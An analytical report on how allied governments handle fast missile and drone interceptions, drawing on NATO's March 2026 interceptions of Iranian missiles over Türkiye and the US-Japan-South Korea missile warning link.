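# Pre-delegated and automated interception in allied air and missile defence

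## How allied air defence works, and why fast decisions worry governments

Integrated air and missile defence (IAMD) joins the sensors, command posts and weapons of several armed services or states into one system against aircraft, drones and missiles. NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, has run such a system since 1961. It began as a fixed belt of defences against Soviet aircraft and now, as NATO describes it, covers all types of air and missile threats from all directions. In north-east Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea exchange missile warnings but have no common command. An ally in such an arrangement can detect threats farther away than it could alone, but part of its defence then depends on equipment and officers under other governments' control.

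That dependence raises the questions of whether fast engagement displaces consultation among allied governments and whether one member's response commits the others. An engagement is the use of a weapon against an aircraft, drone or missile, from the order to fire to the result.

On 4 March 2026, in the first week of the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran, a ballistic missile crossed Iraq and Syria on its way to Türkiye. NATO defences in the eastern Mediterranean destroyed it, according to the Turkish defence ministry's statement in Defence Industry Europe's *NATO intercepts Iranian ballistic missile headed for Turkey*. The next day, NATO's military headquarters, SHAPE, said in *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture* (2026) that in less than ten minutes NATO personnel had identified the missile, confirmed its trajectory, alerted defences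 on land and at sea, and launched an interceptor. SHAPE's spokesman, Colonel Martin O'Donnell, later said that the missile was also destroyed within those ten minutes, according to Turkish Minute's *NATO says it intercepted last week's Iran-fired missile headed for Turkey*.

The governments acted more slowly than the commanders. On the day of the interception, the commander of NATO's Air Command also raised the readiness of missile defences across the whole alliance. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the officer who commands NATO's operations and its air and missile defence system, agreed to keep it there. The member states' ambassadors discussed the matter on 5 March, after the missile had been destroyed and the higher readiness had taken effect. NATO (2026) announced that they unanimously supported the higher readiness and condemned Iran's targeting of Türkiye. Three more missiles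 followed that month, the last on 30 March, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey says NATO defences downed fourth inbound Iranian missile* (2026).

### From launch to result

Military texts divide the sequence differently, but six steps recur: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess. One chain of command controls all six in a purely national air defence, whereas in an alliance a different state may be responsible for each step.

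Detection usually starts with satellites, whose infrared sensors pick up the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and with long-range radars, which detect the missile once it climbs above the horizon. For launches from Iran, one of NATO's main sensors is the early-warning radar at Kürecik in central Türkiye. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that American troops operate the radar on Turkish territory.

Once a missile or drone has been detected, tracking establishes its path. A ballistic missile mostly coasts after its engine burns out, so computers can estimate its impact point from a short stretch of flight. A drone or cruise missile can turn, so its destination stays uncertain for longer. Warning data describe a launch, its path and its likely impact point well enough to alert people. A crew needs fire-control data to guide an interceptor, and these must be far more precise and only moments old. Allies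 can share warning data for years without sharing fire-control data.

Identification means establishing what an object is, who sent it and whether it is dangerous. There is little doubt that a ballistic missile on course for a city is dangerous, but there may be doubt about who sent it. After the second interception, on 9 March, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, denied in a call with his Turkish counterpart that the missile had come from Iran. An aircraft that does not answer the radio is harder to judge, since it may be a bomber, an airliner or a private plane that is lost.

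Engagement authority is the right to order or permit an engagement, and a government, a commander or a weapon crew may hold it. *AJP-3.3*, NATO's doctrine for air operations, sets out the command arrangements. SACEUR names an air and missile defence commander, normally the head of the alliance's air forces, whose headquarters is at Ramstein in Germany. This officer maintains a common picture of everything in the air, sets the procedures for when weapons may fire, and coordinates the defence "regardless of system ownership".

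A state still has some authority over units it transfers to NATO control. A national representative, whom NATO calls the "red card holder", should accompany the units and can veto a mission that breaches a national caveat, a limit the government sets on what its forces may do under allied command. The representative has time to veto an air raid planned for the next day, but much less time to veto the interception of a missile already in flight. SHAPE's account of 4 March goes directly from alerting the defences to launching the interceptor, and does not name the person who gave the order.

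It is not certain whose weapon fired. The Turkish ministry credited NATO, but Turkish Minute (2026) reported that an unnamed American military source had told the journalist Michael Weiss that a US Navy ship fired a Standard Missile 3, which destroys ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. One anonymous source is thin evidence, but the two accounts are compatible because the alliance's missile shield consists largely of American equipment. NATO lists its key elements as two American interceptor sites in Poland and Romania, US destroyers based at Rota in Spain, and the Kürecik radar. In this case, integration shifted the interception from the state under attack to its allies. Türkiye had its own Russian-made S-400 but did not use it. L'Orient Today reported the defence ministry's explanation that NATO's integrated defences were quicker and more effective.

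In the last step, assessment, crews check whether the interceptor hit and decide whether to shoot again. NATO layers its defences so that there is more than one chance to intercept. Someone also has to identify any debris that falls. The fragment that landed in Dörtyol, in the Turkish province of Hatay, on 4 March came from the interceptor. It hurt nobody, but it shows that even a successful interception by one ally can drop debris on another's territory.

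### The governments behind the system

The North Atlantic Council is NATO's political decision-making body, and every member has a seat on it. According to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, the Council decides unanimously, without voting, and its ambassadors act on instructions from their capitals. Members negotiate until they all accept a text. NATO describes this process as generally rapid because members consult so often that they tend to know each other's positions beforehand.

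SACEUR, on the military side, is by tradition an American general who also commands US forces in Europe. The US president appoints him and the Council approves the choice. If a member is attacked, he is responsible for all military measures "within his capability and authority", according to NATO's *Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR)*, so a great deal depends on the authority governments have given him beforehand. His two posts also make it hard for outsiders to tell an American act from an allied one. A US destroyer that shoots down a missile may be acting under a NATO plan, American orders, or both, with the same general in command in each case.

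Two articles of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 come up whenever something crosses a member's border. Under Article 4, members consult whenever one of them believes its territory, independence or security is threatened. Members had invoked it nine times by September 2025, according to NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4*. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and each then assists with "such action as it deems necessary". The Council has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, it reached a conditional decision within a day and confirmed it on 2 October, three weeks after the attacks, once it had the results of the investigation.

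NATO consultation can be an exchange of information, a notice of what a government has done or is about to do, or a discussion aimed at a common decision. Its pace varies, and in the following three cases it came after the aircraft or drones had entered allied airspace. When Polish and Dutch jets shot down Russian drones over Poland on 10 September 2025, the ambassadors talked the same day, Global News (2025) reported. Later that month, three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace, and four days afterwards the Council met under Article 4. It met again on 12 August 2026 over airspace violations in Poland and Romania, according to NATO (2026).

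In the Pacific, the United States has separate defence treaties with South Korea, signed in 1953, and Japan, signed in 1960. No treaty obliges Japan and South Korea to defend each other, and the three countries have no counterpart to the North Atlantic Council or to SACEUR. They have no standing body in which all three would have to agree on an interception by one of them, even if it affected the other two.

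### The worry in four premises

Governments argued about speed and consultation long before ballistic missile defence. In April 1954 the Council adopted a Canadian resolution that urged members to bring political developments to each other's attention. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, supported it with a reservation: in a sudden emergency "it was more important to take action than to discuss the emergency". Faster weapons and better computers have since turned that reservation into a longer argument:

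1. Threats arrive faster than allied governments can consult.
2. So governments grant the authority to fire in advance.
3. So machines make more of the decision.
4. So one member's response commits the others before they have spoken.

Current policy gives some grounds for each of these worries. The ten minutes of 4 March are evidence for the first. On the grant of authority, NATO's air doctrine favours letting subordinate commanders carry out their missions on their own authority, expressly because this shortens the decision cycle. European Pravda (2026) reported that in June 2026 member states wanted to give SACEUR more freedom to shoot down drones before their leaders met in Ankara the following month. Under pre-delegation, a government grants engagement authority before an incident, under stated conditions, and no further political approval is needed once those conditions are met. Rules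 of engagement, the orders that state when, against what and how force may be used, usually set out these conditions.

The same doctrine accepts that weapon systems may operate in automatic modes, provided that there is "appropriate human-machine interaction" and clear human responsibility. That passage does not define "appropriate". At Ankara in July 2026, allied heads of state and government declared that they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and adopting powerful AI models (NATO, 2026). The declaration does not tie either project to air defence, so it is evidence of little more than a general direction.

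In the spring of 2026, allied governments had a clear reason to fear being committed to a war. Many had criticised the American strikes on Iran, and European allies declined President Trump's requests to help protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz while the fighting lasted (Congressional Research Service, *NATO*, 2026). These governments wanted to stay out of the war, but their alliance's defences were shooting down Iranian missiles.

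The list links its premises with "so", but each premise can be true while the next is false. A missile may arrive too quickly for the Council to decide and still leave the decision with a government. A defence minister can approve or refuse an interception by telephone in a minute without asking any ally, and some governments may prefer to let a stray drone crash in a field rather than allow a junior officer to shoot. Governments that do pre-delegate may delegate only to people, such as a fighter pilot with engagement authority, who can look at the target and hold fire.

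Automated engagement is a narrower concept than fast decision-making or pre-delegation. It means that a machine selects the target and fires unless a person stops it, or without anyone being able to stop it in time. Even then, it need not affect other states. When a warship's last-resort gun automatically destroys a missile a few seconds from the hull, the ship's allies may have the same choices as before.

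Slow decisions made by people can also commit allies to a conflict. A government might deliberate for a week without consulting its allies, then send crewed aircraft to bomb a launch site. That could draw those allies much deeper into a war than an automatic interception would have.

### Three senses of commitment

One ally's act can "commit" another by creating a legal obligation, by putting it under political pressure, or by leading the adversary to treat it as a party to the fight. People who disagree about entrapment, the risk that an ally draws a state into a conflict it would not have chosen, often mean different things by "commit".

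A government has a legal commitment if doing nothing would break a treaty or another binding rule, and the extent of the commitment depends on the rule's wording. TVP World reported that after the first interception NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the alliance did not intend to invoke Article 5, so the members did not declare that they had a collective duty to respond.

Political commitment can arise without such a clause. An ally's shot, or the attack that provoked it, raises expectations of solidarity, and a government that fails to meet them loses reputation, influence or some of the help it can expect next time. In the dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, this kind of pressure arose without any interception. The European governments that declined to help were free to do so, but Trump responded by criticising NATO more sharply. Such pressure varies in strength and can begin before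 a shot, when allies agree to common plans, or long after one.

Allies have least control over how the adversary views their involvement. A state at war may decide that a country has joined the other side because it hosts a radar, lets a destroyer use its port or passes on tracking data, regardless of what its parliament has voted or the treaties provide. It may also decide that the country has not joined. Pezeshkian's denial in March 2026 left Iran and Türkiye room to avoid treating each other as enemies, even as debris from the missiles and interceptors fell on Turkish soil.

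## What the United States, Japan and South Korea share

On 19 December 2023 the United States, Japan and South Korea activated a permanent link for sharing warning data on North Korean missiles. South Korea's defence minister, Shin Won-sik, said at the time that it carries each missile's launch site, flight path and expected impact point, according to Choi's *Explainer-US, Asian allies launch system to track North Korea missiles in real-time*. Until then the United States had given such information to each ally separately, and the three had pooled it only during exercises, mainly from sensors at sea. Yang's *What is the Source of Shared Information* reports Shin as saying that they would now share data around the clock, including data from radars on land.

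Data from a South Korean radar still reach Japan through the US military. They pass from South Korea's missile defence control centre to a centre at US Forces Korea, then to US Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii, and then to American and Japanese forces in Japan. Japanese data travel the other way. According to Yang's *South Korea, US, and Japan to Share North Korean Missile Information*, both halves of this route existed before 2023, and the connection in Hawaii was new. Automated systems relay the data in real time, so Seoul and Tokyo presumably consent to the exchange in advance rather than launch by launch.

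### Why each country sees only part of a flight

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves away, so a distant missile stays hidden until it climbs high enough. A radar at sea level cannot detect a missile below a height of roughly d²/2R, where d is the distance to the missile and R is about 8,500 km. This value of R is somewhat more than the Earth's true radius, to allow for the way air bends radar waves. The minimum height is about 4 km at a distance of 250 km, 21 km at 600 km and 59 km at 1,000 km.

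These heights matter because many North Korean missiles fly low. In March 2021 South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that two short-range missiles had flown 450 km and reached a height of 60 km. North Korea gave the distance as 600 km, and a month later the South Korean defence minister accepted that figure. The military said the Earth's curvature had caused blind spots in its radar coverage, according to Janes' *Seoul says North Korean SRBMs test-launched on 25 March travelled 600 km*. By the formula, a radar 1,000 km away could have detected such a missile only near the top of its flight.

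Japan's radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, whereas South Korea's can detect it just after launch, according to Masashi Murano of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cited in *Japan, U.S. and South Korea to share missile-warning data from next month* (Dominguez, 2023). South Korean forces typically need 30 seconds to a minute to detect a launch, according to Yang. Japan is better placed to track a missile as it comes down in the sea between the two countries.

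American early-warning satellites cover the whole of North Korea. In April 2022 North Korea tested two missiles that flew low and travelled only about 110 km. Neither South Korea nor Japan reported the test in real time, and the first public report came from American authorities in Guam, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

### What the agreements permit

Seoul and Tokyo took almost a decade to accept a permanent exchange, and at first they agreed to share information only through an intermediary. In December 2014 the three defence ministries signed an arrangement for sharing classified information on North Korea's nuclear and missile threats. South Korea would not give military information directly to Japan, AFP reported in *US allies agree trilateral accord on N Korea intelligence* (2014). Under the *Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement* (2014), the South Korean or Japanese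 ministry could instead give the information to the US Department of Defense, which would mark it as classified and pass it on. Sharing was voluntary, and the arrangement was not legally binding.

Japan and South Korea signed a direct agreement, the *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Military Information*, in November 2016. It sets out how each side must protect the other's secrets but does not require either to share any. Under Article 6, the recipient needs written approval before it passes information to a third country or uses it for a purpose other than the one for which it was provided. If Seoul supplied data only to warn people, Tokyo might therefore need permission to use the data to aim a weapon.

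In August 2019, during a dispute over trade and Japan's colonial rule of Korea, South Korea announced that it would let the agreement lapse. It reversed the decision in November, hours before the agreement was due to expire. Each country had reason to want the other's data that year. Japan had lost track of missiles that South Korea followed, and *Japan's Failed Twice to Track North Korean Missiles*, published by The National Interest, predicted that expiry would slow the exchange of data but not stop it. South Korea's own Aegis warships, which carry powerful radars, missed five launches between May and September, some because the missiles were out of range (Defense News, 2019).

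Relations improved after Yoon Suk Yeol became South Korea's president in May 2022. That November, the three leaders announced in the *Phnom Penh Statement on Trilateral Partnership for the Indo-Pacific* (2022) that they intended to share warning data in real time. In August 2023, *The Spirit of Camp David* (2023) set the end of the year as the deadline. By November the data-sharing mechanism was in final testing, and it entered service five weeks later.

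None of these texts gives anyone engagement authority. The *United States-Japan-Republic of Korea Trilateral Ministerial Joint Press Statement* (2023), issued by the three defence ministers on the day the link was activated, says the link is for detecting and assessing North Korean missiles to keep their peoples safe. It does not mention interceptors or a joint commander. The technical procedures are not public, so a secret understanding is conceivable, but it would seem inconsistent with what the leaders signed at Camp David. In a separate pledge to consult each other, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they reserved each country's freedom to act for its own security and ruled out new legal rights or obligations. According to IANS's *US, S.Korea, Japan commit to consult in event of common threat*, a South Korean presidential official added that a country that saw no threat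 to itself would not even have to share information.

Each government therefore decides for itself whether to fire, under rules that differ between Japan and South Korea.

### When an ally's sensor helps aim the weapon

Journalists sometimes describe the link as more than a warning system. When the ministers announced their plan in June 2023, Breaking Defense's *US, Japan, South Korea announce push to boost missile defense data sharing* (2023) referred to data for "missile defense targeting". Targeting requires fire-control data. A warning is still useful if the predicted impact point is several kilometres off, but an interceptor that destroys its target by colliding with it has to get close enough for the small sensor in its nose to find it. A missile travelling at 2 km a second covers 10 km in five seconds, and if it manoeuvres during that time, a computer cannot reliably predict its position.

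American forces use the terms "launch on remote" and "engage on remote" for two of the steps between an alarm and a fully shared engagement.

| Use of an ally's data | What the ally's sensor supplies | What the shooter's own radar does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Launch site, path and probable impact point | Nothing, if the aim is only to alert people |
| Cueing | A part of the sky to search | Finds and tracks the target, then guides the interceptor |
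| Launch on remote | A track good enough for firing | Finds the target after the launch and takes over the guidance |
| Engage on remote | A track for the flight of the interceptor, until its own sensor finds the target | Need never detect the target |

The United States has demonstrated both kinds of remote firing. In April 2011 an American destroyer launched an interceptor at a test missile using tracking data from a radar on Wake Island, in the Pacific. In December 2018 a land-based launcher in Hawaii destroyed a target using only data from remote sensors. Remote firing is useful because a crew that does not have to wait for its own radar can fire earlier and intercept the missile farther away.

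With cueing, the shooter could carry out the same interception without help if its own radar found the target in time. With launch on remote, the shooter fires when only the ally's sensor is tracking the target, so the shot depends on the ally's data. With engage on remote, the ally's data guide the interceptor for most of its flight. This can reasonably be called participation rather than sharing, and launch on remote comes close to it. The ally still has no authority to order a shot, though it can prevent one by cutting off the data.

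Sharing command is separate from sharing sensor data. A commander with authority over two countries' units can assign a target to one of them even if their radars cannot exchange a track, as air defence officers did by voice for decades. Two countries could also fire interceptors using each other's sensor data while each kept its own chain of command. The United States, Japan and South Korea do neither, and their planning remains largely bilateral. When American and South Korean officers took a course on air and missile defence for Korea, a Japanese colonel attended as an observer, according to Pacific Air Forces' *Pacific IAMD Center hosts Korea Tabletop Academy*.

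The first real use of the link, on 14 January 2024, came close to cueing. An American satellite detected a launch from inland North Korea, and South Korean forces tracked the missile as it climbed. Japan's forces received the data through the Americans and began tracking earlier than they could have alone, according to Asia News Network's *Japan, US, South Korea swiftly shared radar information for first time* (2024). Japan sent its own data back. But Japanese radars appear to have lost the missile before it fell into the sea, since Japan announced a flight of at least 500 km and South Korea one of about 1,000 km.

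Nobody tried to intercept that missile, but a Japanese defence ministry source told the outlet that starting to track "even a second faster" could improve the chance of an interception. So warning data can help a weapon crew even though the crew cannot use them to aim. Japan seems to value the link partly for this reason, as well as for warning the public.

The three navies have gone somewhat further in exercises. Off Hawaii in August 2022, their ships searched for and tracked a ballistic target while sharing information over tactical data links, the radio networks that let warships see one another's tracks (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *U.S., Republic of Korea, and Japan Participate in Missile Defense Exercise* (2022)). On 17 April 2023, they practised connecting the networks of their Aegis ships, according to Janes. Remote firing requires such networks, but accounts of the two exercises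 do not mention any ship firing on another country's track.

### The radar at Kürecik

Since 2011, when Türkiye agreed to host an American radar at Kürecik as part of NATO's missile defence, it has faced the problem of who may use the radar's data. The radar is an AN/TPY-2, the same type as the two American radars in Japan. Its data on Iranian launches could help defend Israel as well as NATO members. The Turkish government, then in a bitter dispute with Israel, insisted that Israel should not benefit. In February 2012 NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said in Ankara that the alliance shared the system's data only among its members.

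That assurance covered NATO's use of the data, but American officials had left open the possibility of combining data from US sensors around the world, including those in Türkiye and Israel. Both positions could be true, because the United States can use its own copy of a track without sending it through a NATO network, and Ankara could not easily check whether it was doing so.

The distinction between warning and fire-control data helps show what Ankara had at stake. If an early alert from Kürecik sent Israelis to their shelters, Türkiye would have helped save lives in a country it was quarrelling with. If an American destroyer used a track from Kürecik to fire at a missile bound for Israel, equipment in Türkiye would have contributed to an engagement, although no Turkish officer had authority over the ship. Iran cannot see what the data are used for and might not care about the difference.

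The case also shows a limit to the distinction between warning data and fire-control data. The same precise radar track can serve both purposes, depending on how much detail the operator passes on, how quickly and to whom. South Korea and Japan have an advantage over Türkiye because they own many of the sensors that feed their link and can withhold data at the source. Once the data reach Hawaii, however, both countries, like Türkiye, depend on an American promise about how the data will be used.

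### The link in 2026

The three leaders who created the link hoped to protect it from changes of government, and it has outlasted all of them, though with some strain. On 15 July 2026 the three countries' top military officers met in Washington and agreed to deepen security cooperation and continue Freedom Edge, their annual exercise. Their joint statement, as reported in *South Korea, US, Japan military chiefs agree to deepen security cooperation* (Hwang, 2026), contained nothing about the warning link. The omission may mean only that the link had become routine. In separate talks, the South Korean and Japanese chiefs agreed to strengthen intelligence sharing.

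Diplomats confer separately by telephone, exchanging assessments and discussing responses long after the warning link has been used. On 29 October North Korea fired around ten short-range missiles, and senior officials of the three foreign ministries spoke the next day (The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, Japan discuss N. Korea's latest missile launches by phone*, 2026). The same officials had talked on 21 September, the day after North Korea's 14th ballistic missile launch of the year (The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, Japan hold consultations over N. Korea's latest missile launches*, 2026).

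A North Korean launch on 25 June raised doubts about whether South Korea was still receiving all the information it needed. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff disclosed no details that day, and the public learned of the launch from North Korean state media the next day. A South Korean outlet suggested that American limits on intelligence had kept Seoul from tracking the weapons in real time. The defence ministry replied that South Korean and American forces had detected and tracked several projectiles between 7:27 and 8:20 a.m., according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea closely coordinates with US after belated disclosure* (2026). The Joint Chiefs normally announce only ballistic missile launches, and North Korea said it had tested rocket artillery, shells and warheads, so the delay is weak evidence that the link failed. The ministry's account is also weak evidence that the three-way link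 worked, because it did not mention Japan.

The United States did limit the intelligence it shared with South Korea. In March South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, publicly named Kusong as the site of a North Korean uranium enrichment plant. *US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains* (Teo, 2026) reports that Washington treated this as a leak and told Seoul in early April that it would restrict satellite-derived intelligence. In October the chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs confirmed partial restrictions to parliament, but said they had not weakened the country's defences. At Washington's request, South Korea's intelligence agency was also left out of a three-way meeting on North Korean hacking in June.

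Missile data seem to have been exempt. On 10 October the broadcaster SBS reported that the United States had limited the intelligence it shared on North Korea to missiles alone (Kim's *U.S. North Korea Intelligence Sharing Limited to Missiles... Effectively Blocked*, 2026). The intelligence agency called such a claim completely untrue and said cooperation continued on many subjects, including missiles, according to The Korea Times' *Spy agency denies report US only shares intelligence on NK missiles* (2026). Both accounts indicate that missile intelligence still flowed. Even so, the dispute shows how much Seoul relies on a partner that is willing to use intelligence as leverage and that also runs the hub of the link.

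The allies have had other disputes at the same time. On 16 August President Trump ordered the Pentagon to scale back drills with South Korea that he called "inappropriate and hostile" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Asian allies stress 'critical cooperation' with US*). In September Japan's defence minister skipped a forum in Seoul after South Korea criticised his visit to a war shrine, although his deputy attended and reaffirmed three-way cooperation (IANS, *South Korea, Japan reaffirm three-way cooperation with US for regional peace*, 2026). Freedom Edge went ahead that month with little publicity. Its survival under a progressive South Korean government surprised observers who had expected the 2023 arrangements to fade, according to IGCC's *The Quiet Progress of Military Cooperation between South Korea and Japan*.

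### The objection from Pyongyang and Beijing

Before the link was running, North Korean state media called the plan "a dangerous military action" that would bring the region closer to confrontation, Choi reported. China had already protested in 2016 and 2017 against an American THAAD missile defence battery in South Korea, partly because the battery's radar might cover Chinese territory. To ease that dispute, South Korea's foreign minister told parliament in October 2017 that Seoul would not join an American-led missile defence network, and that cooperation with Washington and Tokyo would not become a military alliance. When the three leaders met at Camp David, China's foreign ministry warned against bringing military blocs into the region.

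Together, these complaints amount to a prediction that the three countries will first share warnings, then connect their radars and ships closely enough to fire using each other's data, and finally build a common missile defence that could also work against China's missiles. Christopher Hughes, a Japan specialist at Warwick University, thought a version of this plausible. He told Dominguez that adding Japanese sensors, "and maybe eventually interceptors", to an American-led system could make China more sensitive.

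The governments' documents lend the prediction some support. At Camp David the leaders promised "enhanced ballistic missile defense cooperation" in the same passage as the warning link, and the White House listed the link under that heading in its fact sheet, *The Trilateral Leaders' Summit at Camp David* (2023). Freedom Edge now includes missile defence. Adding fire-control data would also be easier now that the three militaries have a common connection and practise using it.

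The three governments have replied mainly by describing the link's purpose. In December 2023 their ministers limited it to missiles launched by North Korea and said it was meant to protect their populations. North Korea's repeated launches make that explanation credible, but it doesn't address the objection, which is about the link's future. The best evidence about that future is the three governments' record since the link was activated almost three years ago. They have announced neither an exchange of fire-control data nor a joint command, and have struggled at times to agree on ordinary exercises and intelligence.

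Beijing has less reason to be reassured than this record might suggest. The three countries limit the missile data they share to North Korean missiles, but they could change that rule without moving any radars.

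## Whether there is time to consult

Japan values even a second of earlier tracking because a missile leaves so little time to act. The first premise of the argument about speed is that allied governments cannot consult in that time. A simple time budget can test it. The budget starts with the threat's flight time and subtracts the time that sensors need to detect and track it, the interceptor's own flight, and a safety margin for delays and for destroying the missile well before it lands:

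decision time = flight time − detection and tracking − interceptor flight − safety margin

A ballistic missile that flies for ten minutes might leave 600 − 90 − 150 − 60 = 300 seconds for deciding. These are plausible round figures for illustration, since armed forces seldom publish the real deductions. A commander who wants to know whether the first interceptor has hit before firing a second may need to set aside up to 150 more seconds, which could halve the time for deciding.

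In Associated Press' *Missile Defence 101*, the physicist David Wright and the rocket analyst Markus Schiller estimated that a North Korean attack would reach Seoul in between almost no time and six minutes, and Tokyo in ten or eleven minutes. The lower figure for Seoul is for artillery shells fired from just across the border. According to The Independent, a Japanese government document gives a flight time of about ten minutes for the 1,600 km to Okinawa. BBC's *North Korea missile* (2017) recorded that a missile North Korea launched at 06:57 on 15 September 2017 passed over the northern Japanese island of Hokkaido between 07:04 and 07:06.

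The table subtracts the same 300 seconds from each of these times, and from those of a slow drone.

| Threat | Time to target | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Missile to Seoul | Up to 6 minutes | Up to 1 minute |
| Missile to Hokkaido | About 7 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Missile to Okinawa | About 10 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Missile to Tokyo | 10 to 11 minutes | 5 to 6 minutes |
| Drone at 180 km/h, detected 100 km away | 33 minutes | 28 minutes |
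| Same drone, detected 41 km away | 14 minutes | 9 minutes |

The figure for Seoul is probably a little low. Patriot batteries hit missiles as they descend, so their interceptors need less than 150 seconds. South Korean forces also detect a launch within 30 to 60 seconds, though they then need time to track it. Japan's public alerts give a rough upper limit on detection time. In September 2017 the government sent its alert three minutes after the launch. If the crews had needed all three minutes to get a usable track, they would have had about 30 seconds to decide whether to intercept a missile aimed at Hokkaido.

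Public alerts can take several minutes. In October 2022 North Korea launched a missile over Japan at about 7:23, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Medium-Range Ballistic Missile Launched from Mujang-ri Area, Jagang Province*, and the public alert came at around 7:30, according to International Business Times. Military crews may well have been tracking the missile before the alert.

A drone seems to leave ample time to consult only if someone detects it early. A radar at sea level cannot detect a drone flying at 100 metres until it comes over the horizon, about 41 km away. Radars on hills, masts or aircraft detect it sooner. The crew may also spend much of the extra time working out where the drone is going.

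An official could reach one defence minister by telephone in five minutes, and perhaps the ministers of two or three countries in 28 minutes. Neither period is long enough for 32 governments to instruct their ambassadors and agree on a text. The premise that there is no time to consult is therefore sound for a joint decision on a single missile, and usually for a joint decision on a drone. It is weaker for a telephone call between two governments, and weaker still for a decision by a single government.

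### Rules, shots and consequences

Governments can consult about the rules for firing, a particular shot, or the consequences of an incident. Talks about the rules settle who may fire, at what and under which conditions, and can last for months. Talks about a particular shot have to fit into the time budget. After an incident, governments can discuss who was responsible, whether to send reinforcements and whether to invoke a treaty.

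A missile's speed directly prevents consultation only on whether to shoot it down. Governments can still consult afterwards, but the speed can affect those talks too, because by then an ally has fired, debris may have landed and the adversary may have responded. Governments that review one interception can also change the orders for the next. The four interceptions of March 2026 gave NATO's members several chances to do this.

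### Four missiles in March 2026

On 4 March, NATO forces detected and destroyed the first missile in less than ten minutes. If detection and tracking took 90 seconds and the interceptor flew for 150 seconds, as in the illustration, less than six minutes remained for everything else.

Governments consulted in those minutes would have had little information to act on, since officials disagreed even afterwards about where the missile was heading. Turkish Minute reported that, according to an American military source, Iran had aimed it at İncirlik, a Turkish air base that hosts US forces. According to The Daily Beast, a Turkish official told AFP that the target was probably a military site in Cyprus, which is not a NATO member, and that the missile had veered off course. If the Turkish official was right, NATO destroyed a missile that was heading for Turkish territory but that Iran had not meant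 for any ally.

The air commander who raised the alliance's readiness that day had good reason not to wait for the Council, since another missile might have followed within minutes. He also recommended keeping the higher level until the threat from Iran's attacks subsided. This recommendation was less urgent, and the ambassadors discussed it the next day.

The allies also had time to consider whether to invoke the treaty. Türkiye said on 4 March that it would keep consulting NATO and other allies, but its senior officials did not mention Article 4, the clause on formal consultation, and did not answer when Reuters asked about it (Gumrukcu, 2026, *Turkey says NATO defences destroyed incoming Iran missile*). The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said there was no sense that the incident would trigger Article 5, the collective defence clause. The next day Rutte said, "Nobody's talking about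 Article 5" (Gray, 2026, *NATO's Rutte does not see need to invoke Art. 5*).

Türkiye complained to Iran instead. Its foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, telephoned his Iranian counterpart to protest, and on 5 March Iran's General Staff denied having fired at Türkiye, which it called a friendly country.

The second missile, on 9 March, entered Turkish airspace before NATO forces shot it down. Debris fell on empty fields in the southern province of Gaziantep and hurt nobody, according to the Associated Press's *NATO defenses shoot down ballistic missile in Turkey* (2026). The Turkish defence ministry said that heeding its warnings was "in everyone's interest".

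Within days NATO had sent a Patriot battery to Malatya, near the Kürecik radar. A Spanish battery had been at İncirlik since 2015. Iran had attacked missile defence radars in Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the first week of the war (Yaylali, 2026, *NATO sends Patriot system to protect key air-defense radar in Turkey*), so the allies had reason to fear for Kürecik too.

NATO forces destroyed a third missile on 13 March after it too had entered Turkish airspace (Hacaoglu and Kozok, 2026, *NATO Intercepts Iranian Missile in Turkish Airspace*). Türkiye asked Tehran to clarify what had happened. It had protested after every incident but had not suggested that it wanted to formally ask its allies for protection (Gumrukcu, 2026, *Turkey says NATO defences intercepted third missile from Iran*). NATO forces shot down a fourth missile that entered Turkish airspace on 30 March.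 By then Iran had denied authorising any of the first three launches and had proposed a joint investigation, according to Al-Monitor.

Türkiye chose not to invoke Article 4, which it had used in a similar position before. In February 2003, before the American invasion of Iraq, it asked for consultations, and its allies sent Patriot batteries and other help. In 2026 it got a battery without making a formal request. The allies clearly still consulted, but in a way that let Ankara treat the incidents as a matter between itself and Tehran.

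The allies had five days between the first interception and the second, then four before the third and 17 before the fourth. A government that objected to the first shot could have asked for tighter rules, or withdrawn any units of its own, before the next missile arrived. No government is known to have done so. The governments' silence is fairly good evidence that they accepted the arrangement, though objecting would have been awkward when the alternative was to leave Turkish towns exposed.

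Alliance officials soon used the interceptions to argue for the system. At a US Senate hearing on 12 March, SACEUR, General Alexus Grynkewich, cited the first two as evidence that the alliance could defend itself. In August the Financial Times reported that Iran had considered attacking American military targets in Europe if the war escalated again. A NATO official responded by pointing to all four interceptions, according to Anadolu Agency (2026).

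### Twelve minutes over Estonia

Three Russian MiG-31 fighters entered Estonian airspace near the island of Vaindloo shortly after nine in the morning on 19 September 2025 and stayed for about twelve minutes. They had filed no flight plans, had no working transponders and were not in radio contact, according to Estonian World's *Estonia's PM*. Finnish jets shadowed them until Italian F-35s took over and escorted them out. Moscow denied that they had entered Estonian airspace.

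NATO's pilots could use those minutes to look at the aircraft, which nobody can do with a ballistic missile. Defense One's *Inside NATO's response to Russia's violation of Estonian airspace* reports that the MiGs had air-to-air missiles but no bombs, which was critical to the decision not to fire. According to NATO, Rutte said at a press conference on 23 September that commanders make such decisions "in real time", using intelligence about an aircraft's intent, weapons and the risk it poses. In this case they saw no immediate threat.

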